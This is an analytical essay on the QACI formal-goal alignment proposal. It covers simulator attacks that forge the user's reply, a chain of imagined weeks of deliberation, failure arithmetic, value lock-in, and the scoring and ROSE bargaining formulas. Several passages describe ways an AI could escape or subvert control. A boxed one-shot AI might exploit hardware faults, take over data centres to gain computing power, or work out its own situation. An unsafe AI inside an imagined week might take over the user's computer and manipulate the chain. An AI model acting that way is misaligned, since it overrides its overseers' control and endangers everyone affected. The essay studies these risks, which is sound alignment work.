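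Other readers doubt that the attack works at all. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) still had many reservations but came to give it some credence, because Solomonoff induction does not take into account that it must run on a computer inside the universe it predicts. A commenter on that post expected the attack to fail once somebody tried to formalise it, and pointed out that any real machine could only approximate Solomonoff induction, so the argument might not apply to such a machine.

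That last point is less reassuring for QACI. An approximate predictor may never account for distant simulators, but QACI's goal is the exact value of a sum that includes them, and the AI is supposed to estimate that value as well as it can. If simulators dominate the sum, a more capable AI would be more likely to discover this and act on it. The attack also may not depend on details of the Solomonoff prior, since David Matolcsi (2024) presents it as a special case of a simpler, more general argument.

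Leake already had doubts about this part of QACI before the June formula. A commenter on the story of Cindy suggested that somewhere in a large enough multiverse, aliens fake the whole scene for every possible stream of personal data, and Leake was also not confident that such data would stop them. One hope in the dialogue is that people inside QACI will devise a decision theory that removes the problem. Another idea there is a threat-resistant bargaining rule between scoring functions. Both ideas can protect the AI only if enough of the weight already belongs to the real Cindy.

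Leake and Persson also mention that QACI could return a utility function over worlds instead of scores for actions. The AI might then notice that it can affect very little in a simulation that the simulators will soon switch off, and give more weight to the cases in which it is in the real world, where much more depends on its action. They were not sure how to achieve this or whether it would help. It would protect the AI's choice of action, but it would not protect the utility function if the simulators had already replaced it.

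### Whether a proof could exclude every attack

PreDCA, the proposal that inspired QACI, has the same problem. Its AI has to identify its user among all the agents in its hypotheses, and simulators may try to pass for that user. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* argues that a model of human psychology would have to be very precise to tell humans from the best imitators. Its main objection is that the AI must still search an immense space of hypotheses for the true one, and the designers would have only approximate methods for removing the hostile ones. Since the hypotheses determine what the AI does, this search might be as dangerous as searching all possible programs for one to use as the AI.

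One version of PreDCA recognises an agent as a user if it responds to the AI quickly enough, with a causal loop between them shorter than some threshold. In the discussion that followed, the critic proposed that simulators could alter the simulated world so that they met this threshold and the real user didn't. Kosoy answered that the simulation must match what the AI observes, or the AI will rule it out. The simulation therefore has to compute how the user responds to the AI, so the simulators can't make that loop much slower than it really is.

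The critic then suggested microscopic changes in places the AI has not yet observed closely, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy replied that a small delay would leave the user inside the threshold. She worried more about a coarse simulation, in which the user behaves correctly but contains too little detail to register as an agent. PreDCA might then need a definition of a coarse-grained agent, and Kosoy said working this out would require more of the mathematics.

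They disagreed more sharply about the general question. The critic thought that no training procedure could guarantee safety from such attacks, because there are too many kinds of attack and too many hypotheses. Kosoy pointed to cryptography, where protocols resist every attack in an immense space. She hoped to turn her informal arguments into a theorem or a well-supported conjecture that would hold if the model's assumptions and some very plausible conjectures in complexity theory were true.

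Kosoy is right that a large number of attacks doesn't rule out a proof. Cryptographers usually avoid checking attacks one by one by showing that any program that broke the protocol could also solve a problem widely believed to be infeasible, such as factoring very large numbers. But this requires a definition of what counts as a break and a limit on the attacker's resources. PreDCA has no theorem of this kind yet, so the critic's worry about it remains unanswered.

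A proof would be harder to find for QACI. In Kosoy's argument, the simulation has to stay consistent with an ongoing interaction between the AI and the user. QACI's AI makes one decision from a fixed set of files, so a forgery only has to match those files, and the AI makes no further observations that could expose it before the decision. To state the theorem, the designers would also have to define the correct location exactly, which is what the location formula is supposed to do.

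QACI's one guarantee that covers every decoder at once is that accidental matches have an expected weight of 2^(−*n*), and it holds only because the designers choose the blob independently of the world-state. A forger who has copied the file, or who produces every possible file in some branch, violates this condition. To extend the guarantee to such forgers, the designers would need a fact about Cindy's computer that a forger cannot reproduce with a smaller penalty, and both the simplicity weight and the discount for time allow reproductions with smaller penalties.

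## Chaining answers into a long deliberation

If a query reaches Cindy as planned, she has about a week to define the goal of a superintelligence, which is too little time to do it well. QACI gives her more time by letting her reply contain further queries. She can write an expression that sends her notes to another imagined Cindy, who continues working on the goal.

### A chain of three weeks

In what follows, QACI(*q*) is the text of the heaviest valid reply to *q*, and Eval is the rule that turns a text into the mathematical object it describes. A chain of three calls looks like this:

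```
QACI(q1) = "Eval(QACI(q2))"    q1: what should the utility function be?
QACI(q2) = "Eval(QACI(q3))"    q2: the notes from the first call
QACI(q3) = "U"                 q3: the notes from the second call
```

To find the value of the first reply we need the value of the second, and for that we need the third, which is the finished goal U. Therefore

Eval(QACI(*q*1)) = Eval(QACI(*q*2)) = Eval(QACI(*q*3)) = U

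All three calls cover the same calendar week. Each Cindy starts on the same morning with the same memories, opens the file and finds what the previous Cindy wrote.

The makers choose *q*1 and the imagined Cindys write every later question, so the AI chooses none of them. If it could, it might look for a question that pushed Cindy towards an easy goal. Leake first describes a simple loop where each reply becomes the next question until a reply begins with an agreed phrase such as "okay, i'm done for sure:". Expressions are more flexible because each Cindy can decide how many further calls to make and how they depend on each other.

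To write a query as mathematics, Cindy needs the initial state α of her universe, the insertion function γ_q and the shared location information ξ, none of which she can know. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, she therefore writes a function, and the formula passes it these three inputs along with the question blob and the observation blobs. A character in the dialogue asks why she couldn't write out the whole definition again, including the search for the question blob. Leake answers that errors would accumulate. If the right location has 90 percent of the weight, a chain that searched again at each of 100 calls would find it every time with a probability of 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent. With one search for the whole chain, the probability stays at 90 percent.

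Expressions that refer to other replies can also contradict themselves, because Eval would have to interpret texts that mention Eval. Suppose Cindy's reply to *q* means "if the reply to *q* has a value, fail; otherwise return 0". If this reply has a value, it fails and so has none, but if it has none, it returns 0, which is a value. A reader who tried to restate QACI formally raised a problem of this kind and traced it to Tarski's theorem, which shows that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences.

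This reader preferred to solve the problem by defining a separate QACI for each level in a series and letting a reply contain only queries from lower levels. A chain of a million calls could start at level 1,000,000 and count down. If the makers don't want to set a limit, they can start at the ordinal ω, which comes after all the whole numbers. The first Cindy then chooses any whole number as the next level, and every chain still ends. Leake and Persson require only that Eval read texts in "some formal language", so somebody would still have to add the levels.

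### Branches and computations too large to run

A reply can also start several calls and pass their results to a later one. Here a Cindy wants three others to check her notes, and a fourth to read what they found:

```
let A = QACI("Find the errors in these notes: ... Copy 1")
    B = QACI("Find the errors in these notes: ... Copy 2")
    C = QACI("Find the errors in these notes: ... Copy 3")
in  Eval(QACI("Three reports on the notes: " + A + B + C))
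```

The copy numbers are necessary because a query is a mathematical function, so the same question always gets the same reply. A different number at the end of the question may be enough to make Cindy's week go slightly differently. The graph is acyclic, so no call depends on its own result. Leake imagines giant graphs of this kind, in which the person answering a later call notices when an earlier call has failed and continues with the work from the other calls.

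The text that Cindy passes on may include the result of a computation, however large. Suppose she wants a proof of some conjecture and would accept one of up to 100 megabytes. There are about 2^800,000,000 texts to check. She writes

```
Eval(QACI("Result of the search: " + ShortestProof(conjecture, 100 MB)))
```

ShortestProof stands for a search through all those texts that returns the shortest valid proof, or the word "none". Because the search is finite, it has a definite result, which the next Cindy finds in her file. In the dialogue, Leake describes this as having access to a mathematical oracle.

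No real computer could complete the search, so the AI has to estimate what the next Cindy would read. If it can't tell whether a proof exists, it has to consider what she would do in either case and how likely each case is. The oracle moves the difficulty from Cindy to the AI. If a chain depends on many such results, the AI may know very little about its outcome, even though that outcome is definite.

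### Nineteen thousand years without a memory

A million week-long intervals make about 19,000 years of work. None of those years pass in the real world, because the AI only estimates the result. Leake sees this as an advantage over people trying to solve the same problems in reality, where somebody else may build a dangerous AI before they finish. The imagined Cindys can take as many weeks as they want, provided no single interval lasts too long.

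But nobody in the chain has more than a week of experience with the problem. Readers of Cindy's story objected that she loses her memory after every interval and keeps only what fits in a file. One compared the chain to a processor with a sharp information bottleneck between its steps. The reply was that a gigabyte holds about a billion letters, and more with compression.

Cindy can't read a gigabyte in a week. After the signature, her reply has room for 732 megabytes, or about 122 million words at six characters a word. If she reads 250 words a minute for 60 hours, she gets through 900,000 words, less than 1 percent of the file, and has no time left to think. A larger file wouldn't help, because the limit is how much a person can learn in a week.

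Good tools would help. Leake's first proposal mentions that the file can begin with a script that builds a large piece of software, which each Cindy improves for the next. She could then search the notes, run earlier programs and read only the part she needs. The oracle could check her proofs. Even so, she could not learn a subject in a week if it takes her ten years to understand, unless the chain can break it into pieces that each make sense separately. The success of long chains depends on whether the design of a good goal can be divided like this, which is an open question.

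One defender argued that with unlimited time, even monkeys at typewriters would produce a solution, as long as a human-level intelligence can find one. The defender admitted that the argument depended heavily on that condition. The argument also leaves out how the chain would recognise the solution. A process that produces every possible text also produces many convincing wrong answers, and Cindy has only a week to distinguish them from the right one.

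### How failures add up

Another commenter imagined that, millions of calls into the chain, a truck hits Cindy while she is out for a walk. If the universe has only one history, her reply never exists. The search then finds only false replies, and a chain that evaluates one of them ends in a meaningless goal.

Suppose that 0.1 percent of intervals lose their reply in some such way. A chain of 10,000 calls survives with a probability of 0.999^10,000, which is about 0.005 percent. Leake's response was to ask 1,000 Cindys 1,000 slight variations of each question and filter out missing or garbled replies before passing on the rest. Far fewer copies would be enough if failures were independent, since a step then fails only when all its copies do:

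| Copies at each step | Step fails | 10,000 steps survive | 1,000,000 steps survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | practically never |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 99% | 37% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 99.9% |

A Cindy who dies can't ask for a second attempt, so an earlier Cindy must already have written an expression that includes several copies and a later reader for their replies. The first call has no earlier Cindy to do this, so Leake accepts relying on a small number of Cindys at the start. The makers could reduce the risk of this by writing the first few branches themselves.

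More copies also leave less room for each one's reply. If 1,000 replies have to fit into one question, each gets about a megabyte, and nobody could read them all in a week. Someone or something has to select among them, and mistakes in the selection affect everything that follows.

Wrong replies are harder to handle than missing ones. The same commenter imagined a coffee cup falling on the keyboard and typing rubbish that the AI interprets as mathematics. Most rubbish is not valid mathematics, so the formula discards it and moves on to the next reply, but a misplaced minus sign can leave the expression valid and reverse its meaning. If three copies vote on each step, two correct copies can outvote a wrong one. But if each copy has a 0.1 percent chance of being wrong, at least two will be wrong in about 3 steps per million, and a million-step chain will fail about 95 percent of the time. With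 five copies, this falls to 1 percent. Voting also requires replies that a program can compare, such as yes or no, and two Cindys who write notes for a week will never produce the same text.

Since every interval covers the same week, the makers can wait until the real week is over and check that there was no fire, power cut or illness before they launch the AI. Events that don't depend on the content of the file should mostly go the same way in the imagined weeks. But Cindy will behave differently if she finds a question instead of noise, and the makers can learn little from the real week about accidents that result from this.

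If the universe branches, a truck hitting Cindy in a few branches doesn't prevent an answer, because the formula finds her reply in the others. But the formula gives more weight to early replies when it selects among branches. A later world-state's weight falls with the square of the time since the change, so a reply after one hour gets about 28,000 times as much weight as an equally common reply after a week. Further branching during the week reduces the late reply's weight even more. The valid reply with the most weight may therefore come from a branch where Cindy submitted a hasty draft on the first morning. The makers could prevent much of this by having her computer sign replies only at a fixed hour at the end of the week.

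### Failures that all copies share

Extra copies don't help against a failure that affects all of them at once. If each step has a one-in-a-million chance of such a failure, a million-step chain has a (1 − 10^(−6))^1,000,000, or about 37 percent, chance of avoiding one, so it fails about 63 percent of the time. To reduce the chain's failure rate to 1 percent, the chance per step would have to be about one in 100 million.

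Persuasive bad ideas could cause failures of this kind. An idea stays in the chain only if each Cindy copies it into her notes for the next. Suppose each Cindy keeps a careful but dull argument 99 percent of the time and an exciting one 99.9 percent of the time. After 1,000 steps, the dull argument has a 0.004 percent chance of remaining and the exciting one has a 37 percent chance, regardless of whether either is true. Parallel copies offer little protection because they are all the same person, so what convinces one will probably convince the others. When a commenter raised this, Leake replied only that it seemed unlikely enough for the plan to remain promising.

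Cindy could reduce the danger by running separate groups of calls, with no notes shared between groups, and comparing their conclusions. She could also give a new argument to a Cindy who has not read the notes that led to it. These checks would slow the spread of a bad idea that is convincing only to someone who has read the earlier notes, but they wouldn't stop one that any Cindy would find convincing on first reading.

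A more violent failure would occur if someone built an unsafe AI during one of the imagined weeks. The AI might discover that it is part of a query, take over Cindy's computer and write a reply that serves its own goal. Preferring early replies wouldn't prevent this, because the threat arises before Cindy answers. Leake hoped that it wouldn't happen in any interval. He suggested that a graph of 1,000 Cindys checking each other might help, but then conceded that it probably wouldn't, since the AI could manipulate them too. Leake lists the problem as an open task.

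Extra copies make this danger worse. A graph with 1,000 copies at each of 10,000 steps contains 10 million weeks. If an AI that appeared in any one of them could corrupt everything that follows, a one-in-10-million chance of that per week would ruin about 63 percent of such graphs. A shorter interval would leave less time for an AI to appear, but also less time for Cindy to read and think. One commenter thought the whole alignment community answering over six months was more likely to work than one person answering over a few hours, but noted that it would amplify other problems. This danger is probably one of them, because six months would give somebody about 26 times as long as a week to build the AI.

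If nobody launched such an AI in the real week, most imagined weeks should be safe from outsiders, because they start from the same morning. But the oracle adds a danger that we can't detect from the real week. With unlimited computing power, even a crude program that tries every possible plan could be extremely capable, and a Cindy looking for a shortcut might ask for its output. Her instructions would have to forbid this, or she would have to understand the risk well enough to avoid it.

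Cindy may also be disturbed to learn that she is imagined. When a character in the dialogue asks about this, Leake's stand-in replies that the characters themselves are fictional. The stand-in argues that a fictional person should work out what her authors want and usually cooperate, because their world is more real than hers and she can affect it. The stand-in claims to be able to do this and believes that some other people can too.

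Nobody has been in Cindy's position, so a person's confidence about how she would react is weak evidence. But this risk doesn't accumulate as the others do, because every Cindy makes the discovery for the first time, on the same morning and with the same temperament. If the first one copes, most of the others probably will too, and the earlier ones can leave advice for the later ones. If she is the wrong person for it, the chain is likely to fail near the beginning. For this risk, the choice of user therefore matters more than the length of the chain.

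### Humans consulting HCH

A commenter on Cindy's story called QACI a minor variation on Christiano's idea of HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person has limited time to answer a question and can ask copies of herself smaller questions. Each copy can do the same, which produces a large tree of people who each work on a small part of the problem. Both schemes build a much longer deliberation from short stretches of one person's thinking, so HCH shares QACI's problems with lost context, persuasive ideas and tasks that people can't divide.

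One difference is that a person in HCH receives her copies' replies while she is still working, whereas Cindy never sees the result of a query she writes, because nobody evaluates it until after her week. She has to describe in advance what should happen to the result, and normally arranges for it to go to a later Cindy with her notes. A QACI graph can imitate an HCH tree in this way, but the Cindy who continues after each consultation has to start again from the notes. QACI also allows shapes other than a tree, and Leake says Cindy may replace the whole arrangement with a different process of reflection if she thinks of a better one.

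HCH and QACI also play different roles in building an AI. Christiano used HCH to describe what a certain way of training AI might approximate. In this training, a person works with AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the combination, and that AI becomes the assistant in the next round. This takes many examples of what people do. QACI needs only one real interval, because its files are used only to locate Cindy. But unlike HCH, QACI requires a working definition of counterfactuals and an AI that will pursue a goal written as mathematics.

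Another reader asked why QACI doesn't use a version of HCH instead of its chain. Leake replied that it was unclear how to design such a scheme, and liked that the chain's setup involves no AI. Someone could have explained the idea before the industrial revolution as a way to send messages to your past self at one fixed moment, with magic in place of the mathematics. That moment has already passed when the AI starts, and a supporter listed the protection this gives against manipulation as another difference from HCH. This protection is an advantage if the formula finds the right Cindy. The commenter's comparison is still fair inside the chain, where QACI adds the oracle but has no special protection against HCH's weaknesses.

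### Whose judgement the chain extends

QACI gives its user an enormous amount of power and has no test for whether the user's values are good. A reply on Orthogonal's behalf under *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* accepts that the user gets this much power, but says this isn't an issue because the aim was to let people implement their values anyway. It also says that QACI would maximise diamonds if the people in the interval wanted that.

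The user's values also come from a fixed moment in the past. A character in Leake's dialogue objects that people's values change and that an AI shouldn't lock in the values of 2023. Other characters reply that a reasonable user would ask for a world in which everybody can keep reflecting and choosing, so only her most basic commitments would become permanent. For example, she wouldn't want to be able to become someone who wants everyone to suffer as much as possible. This is a good reply if the user is reasonable, so the outcome depends heavily on who is chosen.

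A critic pressed this point using the Chinese leader Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, as examples. The critic thought they might have had the wrong values, or might have had good values but made terrible mistakes that more intelligence or time would have prevented, and asked how QACI would deal with each possibility.

A supporter of QACI was 60 percent confident that both men, and nearly everyone else, would arrive at almost the same values if they were rational enough and had a good enough decision theory. The makers' choice of person would then matter little. The supporter admitted that the choice would otherwise be a huge problem, and that you could only be sure of solving it by being the chosen person yourself. The likely candidates were alignment researchers, who tend to care about everyone's welfare. The critic answered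 that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before his fraud came to light.

They disagreed most about what power does to a person. The supporter would have been comfortable with an AI that maximised Bankman-Fried's extrapolated volition. The critic didn't trust even their own extrapolated volition, because a person's values in an ordinary society may differ from the values they would have with control over the universe. For example, the young, idealistic Mao should not have trusted his later self. Someone may also reflect badly without knowing it, like a believer who would use a superintelligent assistant to protect their faith from doubt. The critic wanted to develop a social process for reflection that most people could justifiably trust, and to point the AI at that process instead of at one person.

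Cindy's loss of memory between answers helps here. Mao changed over decades in power, but each Cindy has power for only a week, and the next one starts as the person she was on the first morning. Her values can drift from one Cindy to the next only through the notes. But she knows from the start that her reply may decide everything. This could affect her judgement within the week, and it would affect every Cindy in the same way.

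A weaker version of the convergence claim concerns only one person. An old objection to coherent extrapolated volition is that small accidents during reflection could lead the same person to very different goals. Cindy could examine this by starting 100 separate chains with different first notes and having a later Cindy compare the goals they reach. If the goals differ, it is hard to believe that different people would agree. If they match, the accidents she tried make little difference to her, though other people might still reach different goals.

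A group of users would make the result depend less on one person's character, and Leake's original proposal allows this. The makers would then have to decide who belongs to the group and what happens when its members disagree. A 60 percent chance of convergence doesn't justify skipping these decisions, because it leaves a 40 percent chance that the choice of user determines much of the future.

### The people in the imagined weeks

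If the AI estimates Cindy's replies by simulating her in enough detail, the simulations may be conscious. Each would live through a week of hard work under great pressure, and then the AI would stop running it. A graph of a million steps, with 1,000 copies of her at each step, would contain a billion such weeks, or about 19 million years of experience. The mathematical definition doesn't by itself require the AI to create anyone, and rough guesses might be enough for most of the graph. But the AI has more reason to simulate her in detail when her reply is harder to guess.

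The commenter who raised this thought that the AI could save every simulated Cindy and let her live in the good future she helped bring about. Leake agreed and added that the AI could also recompute them later, since the process is deterministic. Leake also said that, as the user, they would probably accept these deaths for a better chance of saving the world.

In the first proposal, Leake expected an aligned AI to protect the simulations because it would care about its own computations as much as about the rest of the world. It would have to recognise a person inside a computation however the computation represents them, which Leake thinks an AI that cares about the world has to be able to do anyway. But the AI runs its first simulations to find out what its goal is, so it would have to guess early on that Cindy objects to careless simulation, much as it has to guess that she objects to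 careless damage to the rest of the world.

Cindy can agree to all this beforehand, but a detailed simulation of her week may also include her family, her colleagues and anyone she writes to, none of whom have consented.

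## From the final answer to the AI's action

When the last imagined Cindy has finished, her chain of replies should evaluate to an action-scoring function, which gives each action available to the AI a number between 0 and 1. QACI must then combine the functions it finds in many universes into one score per action, and a program must use those scores to choose an action. Leake and Persson give a complete formula for the scores, but for the program they specify only what it takes in and what it should return.

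### The top-level formula

The chain starts from a fixed question *q′*0, such as "return a good scoring of actions", with padding to the length of the question blob. For one universe and one location of the question blob, the formula collects every signed reply to *q′*0 and tries to read it as mathematics. When the formula calls for a number, "1+2" evaluates to 3 and "hello" to nothing. Here it calls for a scoring function, so complaints and random characters drop out, and replies that word the same function differently are added together:

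QACI0(α, γ_q, ξ)(*u*) = Σ QACI(α, γ_q, ξ, *q′*0)(π), summed over all replies π that evaluate to *u*

The next step combines all universes and locations:

Weight(*u*) = Σ P(α) · K(ξ) · L(μ1) · L(μ2) · L(*q*) · QACI0(α, γ_q, ξ)(*u*) / Total(α, γ_q, ξ)

P(α) is the prior weight of an initial state, and L is the weight that the location formula gives to one location of a blob. The sum covers every α, every ξ, and every set of locations in which the question comes before the second observation. Total adds up QACI0 over all scoring functions at one question location. The score of an action *a* is then

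Score(*a*) = Σ Weight(*u*) · *u*(*a*), summed over all scoring functions *u*

The makers run whatever action AI(Score) returns. Leake and Persson make the set of actions finite, so at least one action always has the highest score.

Dividing by Total normalises the answers from each question location. Suppose the formula finds the question in two universes, and the files fit the first universe three times as well as the second. Cindy takes a full week to reply in the first universe but replies within an hour in the second, so the discount for time gives the faster reply about 28,000 times as much weight. The division keeps the first universe counting three times as much as the second. Without it, the second would count about 9,400 times as much as the first, although the speed of Cindy's reply is no evidence about which universe is ours.

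Leake also wanted to prevent a long deliberation from reducing a hypothesis's weight, but the published formula does this even without the division. It searches for the reply to *q′*0 and computes the rest of the chain from that reply, so even a million further calls don't reduce the weight.

### Averaging the scores

Suppose the correct locations hold 60 percent of the weight and score a good action A at 0.9 and a bad action B at 0. Accidental mislocations hold 35 percent and score every action at 0.5. An adversary holds the remaining 5 percent and scores A at 0 and B at 1.

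- A: 0.60 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.715
- B: 0.60 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.225

The AI chooses A. If we swap the correct and adversarial shares, A gets 0.220 and B gets 0.775, so the AI chooses B. The real weights add up to far less than 1, because specifying each location takes thousands of bits. All scores shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change.

Each score needs the limit of 1 because without it, a location with a share of 10^(−30) could outweigh all the others if its function returned 10^40. Leake had seen this problem by the time of *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which forces every returned value into a fixed range before weighting it.

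Even an adversary with a small share can affect the choice. If Cindy's function scores an action C at 0.85 and the adversary's scores it at 1, its average is 0.735, so the AI prefers it to A. But an adversary with a 5 percent share can add at most 0.05 to an action's average, and each point of Cindy's score counts for 0.60. The AI will therefore never choose an action that her function scores more than 0.05/0.60, or about 0.083, below her favourite. Whether this limit protects her depends on how she spaced her scores. If her function gives 0.85 to some catastrophe because she didn't look at it closely, an adversary can make the AI choose it. She should leave a wide gap between the actions she could accept and the ones she couldn't, especially since she doesn't know the adversary's share.

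Averaging also favours functions that use the whole range. If a cautious Cindy scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, an adversary who scores them at 0 and 1 needs only a fifth of her weight to cancel her out. Possible remedies in Leake's dialogue include treating extreme scores as less probable and giving each function a fixed budget of votes to spread over all actions. The budget could easily make things worse. If Cindy considers a thousand actions equally good, each gets a thousandth of her votes, or 0.0006 after weighting, while B gets 0.05 from an adversary who puts every vote on it.

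The December sketch contains a different idea for reducing noise. Cindy would see two actions at a time and say which she preferred, once in each order. If a false location always gave the first action as the answer, it would produce one vote for each action, and the votes would cancel.

A reader who wrote a formal restatement of QACI preferred to draw one hypothesis about the world at random and maximise only its scoring function. If 5 percent of the hypotheses were malign, the AI would have a 95 percent chance of following a benign one, whereas averaging would let the malign ones influence every decision. The reader wasn't sure that drawing at random was safer. In the example above it isn't, because averaging always chooses A, while a random draw follows the adversary one time in twenty. If the shares were swapped, averaging would always choose B, while a random draw would leave a 5 percent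 chance of following Cindy. Drawing at random makes sense only if we think the adversary may well have more weight than Cindy.

### Bargaining with ROSE

People can also use scoring functions to make threats. An adversary who can predict what Cindy will write might adopt a policy of giving a score of 1 to whatever she would find most horrible, unless her function gives some credit to what the adversary wants. If their shares are close, she might give in, and the more horrible the threat, the more she might concede.

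Leake and Persson therefore consider replacing the average with ROSE, a bargaining rule from a researcher who writes as Diffractor. A bargaining rule treats the scoring functions as parties with different preferences and is meant to select an outcome that each should accept. Some of these rules reward threats. One of them, the CoCo value, divides the best joint result equally and then corrects for how much each side could hurt the other. If Alice and Bob would each get 50 dollars, but Bob has a button that destroys 100 dollars of Alice's and gains him nothing, this rule has Alice pay Bob 50 dollars. If the button destroyed 200 dollars, she would pay 100, so Bob would profit from building a more destructive button.

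Under ROSE, Alice pays nothing. The rule averages what each party would get over the different orders in which the parties could take the initiative, and Diffractor proved that adding buttons of this kind to a game leaves everyone's payoff unchanged. A threat can still earn a little if carrying it out would benefit the person who makes it. If Bob has a move that gains him 10 dollars and costs Alice 100, she pays him about 10 dollars not to make it. He would get no more if the move cost her 1,000 dollars. One reader thought this was reasonable, since Bob is giving up a real opportunity.

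Using ROSE in QACI raises several problems. Scoring functions can't make money transfers to each other, so QACI would need the general version of the rule, which can have more than one solution. Diffractor suggested bargaining again over which solution to use, with less at stake in each round. ROSE also selects an outcome, while the formula needs a score for every action. The dialogue uses ROSE only on the condition that it can turn a weighted collection of functions into a single function. Leake and Persson mark both averaging and ROSE with a symbol that means "maybe".

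A more basic problem is that an adversary can submit a function that really does give a high score to Cindy's worst outcome, so it doesn't have to bluff. A bargaining rule that uses only the functions would treat this as a genuine preference and might give Cindy a worse outcome to compensate for leaving it unsatisfied.

### One action, and then nothing

Because Leake chose to score actions instead of worlds, the AI only has to look for a string of bits to which a mathematical expression gives a high value. It doesn't need to be told that the expression describes the world it is in. Cindy has to connect actions with their consequences. Her function might give each action its expected utility, based on her utility function over worlds and her account of what would happen if the makers ran that action. The formula gives her function the initial state of the universe and the location of her question,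 so the function can refer to the real world. It must still locate the AI's output there, and the dialogue suggests reusing the location formula for this.

Leake's stand-in argues that an AI built to care directly about the world would take it over and kill everyone to get more computing power, and might also wreck itself because it didn't understand that it was part of the world. An AI that cares only about the score of its output is supposed to lack these motives, but more computing power would also help it find a better output. If it could exploit a hardware fault, take over some data centres and think for another year before answering, doing so would serve its goal, since Score covers only the answer. The AI could also work out its situation, because the observation blobs contain its own code and a full explanation of QACI. Leake accepts that the design doesn't make the AI avoid harm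 through such side channels, and says its makers must box it so that only the chosen action can affect the world.

The AI is "one-shot", meaning it returns a single action, such as a Linux command, and halts. In the dialogue, Leake's stand-in says that the command will almost certainly build and launch a better AI. The dialogue calls the first system AI₀ and its successor AI₁. AI₀ never has to handle new observations or protect its goal from later changes. AI₁ has to do both, and AI₀ has a reason to design it accordingly, because a command that launched a successor that lost its goal would score low.

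This lets the human designers avoid several hard problems, but AI₀ has to solve them inside a box, on the first attempt and without testing its design. The designers could read the command before running it, but they would probably understand little of a program written by a superintelligence. A commenter on the dialogue concluded that the AI would probably have to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked. The commenter wanted an AI that becomes useful gradually, so that people could increase its capability just far enough to save the world. Such an AI could use biotechnology or computer security to end the immediate danger and leave the deeper problems for later. This seemed much less risky to the commenter than solving the theory of self-improvement first.

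Another reader asked whether a one-shot AI could settle for an action that saves the world with decent probability instead of looking for the best one. A threshold such as 0.7 would be useless, because the formula's weights add up to so little that no action's score comes near it. The makers would have to express the threshold relative to the total weight, which the AI can only estimate. They would also have to stop the AI from accepting a command that launched a successor without this restraint.

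### The objection that nobody can compute the goal

People often object to QACI on the grounds that no AI could run all those simulations, or that anyone with the technology to do so could upload some humans instead. Others say that the goal isn't computable, which is literally true. The sum runs over infinitely many universes and programs, and the location formula requires knowing whether a program always halts, which no method can determine for every program.

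*The formal goal is a pointer* replies that the makers don't have to know their values, because the goal only has to point strongly to them. One commenter on the post compares this with the phrase "the contents of the box I see in front of me", which refers to something definite even if the speaker doesn't know what is in the box. The post also assumes that a self-improving AI will come to understand human values very well whatever its goal is, because they are part of the world it models. The goal then only has to make the AI act on those values. If the pointer works, the AI will notice that the enormous expression mostly reduces to human values, and it can skip most of the simulation. If the pointer is broken, the AI will notice that too and pursue whatever the expression actually refers to.

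Leake's stand-in illustrates this with a formula that simulates the universe from its beginning until it reaches the room where the characters are talking, and then determines whether one of them, Shinji, is more likely to be thinking about his father or about the pope's uncle. Nobody could carry out the computation, but everyone in the room can guess the result. Another character objects that humans can guess because they are human. The stand-in replies that the AI can ask humans, so it can always get guesses at least that good.

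This reply conflicts with the box. AI₀ can't consult anyone before it acts, since its command is supposed to be its only influence on the world. It has to make its first guess from the observation blobs, which contain a great deal about people, so its guesses could be good. But AI₁ is the first system in the plan that can consult anyone, and AI₀ has already finished by then.

The December sketch suggests making the guesses with something like logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Leake was hopeful because even a human can make some helpful guesses about which actions the process would favour. A human can do this when the comparison is easy, such as curing a disease versus covering the Earth in concrete. But AI₀ has to compare programs for AI₁, and two of these may differ in a single line that determines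 whether AI₁ keeps its goal.

Searching a large set of actions also makes errors worse. Suppose a million actions each have a true score of 0.5, and the AI's estimates are typically off by 0.1 in either direction. The most overestimated action will appear to score about 0.99 and beat an action whose score the AI correctly estimates at 0.9. An AI that knows how unreliable its estimates are can correct for this by trusting surprisingly high ones less. So the pointer reply answers the objection that nobody can compute Score, but the plan still needs an AI that makes good estimates and can accurately judge how good they are.

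### Why an uncertain AI might be careful

The reader who restated QACI gave an imaginary ideal reasoner the central role. In the restatement, the reasoner studies a mass of data and forms its best model of the long deliberation. The makers ask this model for a reward function, and a perfect learning algorithm trains a system to maximise the reward. Leake objected that this throws away the uncertainty too early. With P(*M*) for the probability that a model *M* of the deliberation is right, and U(*M*, *a*) for the score that the model's answer gives to an action, the two procedures are:

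- restatement: find the *M* with the highest P(*M*), then choose the *a* with the highest U(*M*, *a*)
- Leake's correction: choose the *a* with the highest Σ P(*M*) · U(*M*, *a*), summed over all models

Suppose the AI has three models of what Cindy would conclude. It could immediately rebuild the world according to the first, or launch a successor that learns more before doing anything irreversible.

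| Model | Probability | Rebuild at once | Find out more first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Expected score | | 0.4 | 0.8 |

An AI that acted only on the most likely model would rebuild the world and have a 60 percent chance of ruining it. An AI that maximises the expected score waits, without needing a separate rule to be careful. It will rebuild once it gives the first model a probability above 80 percent, even if it has arrived at 85 percent when the evidence supports only 40. The AI must also have thought of the other two models, since it can't account for a value it has never considered.

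The critic who had raised Mao and Bankman-Fried asked about this period, when an AI is not yet clever enough to understand its goal but can already cause a catastrophe. The critic noted that Leake had named the same problem without offering a visible solution. A supporter of QACI thought the danger applied mostly to humans, because evolution favored people who believed their own lies and so made humans overconfident. The supporter argued that an AI would have no reason to deceive itself and should be more rational for its level of intelligence, but was only 60 percent confident in this and wouldn't stake the universe on it. The critic answered that an AI that learns social skills among other agents may face the same pressures, and that developers already punish AIs for saying things they dislike.

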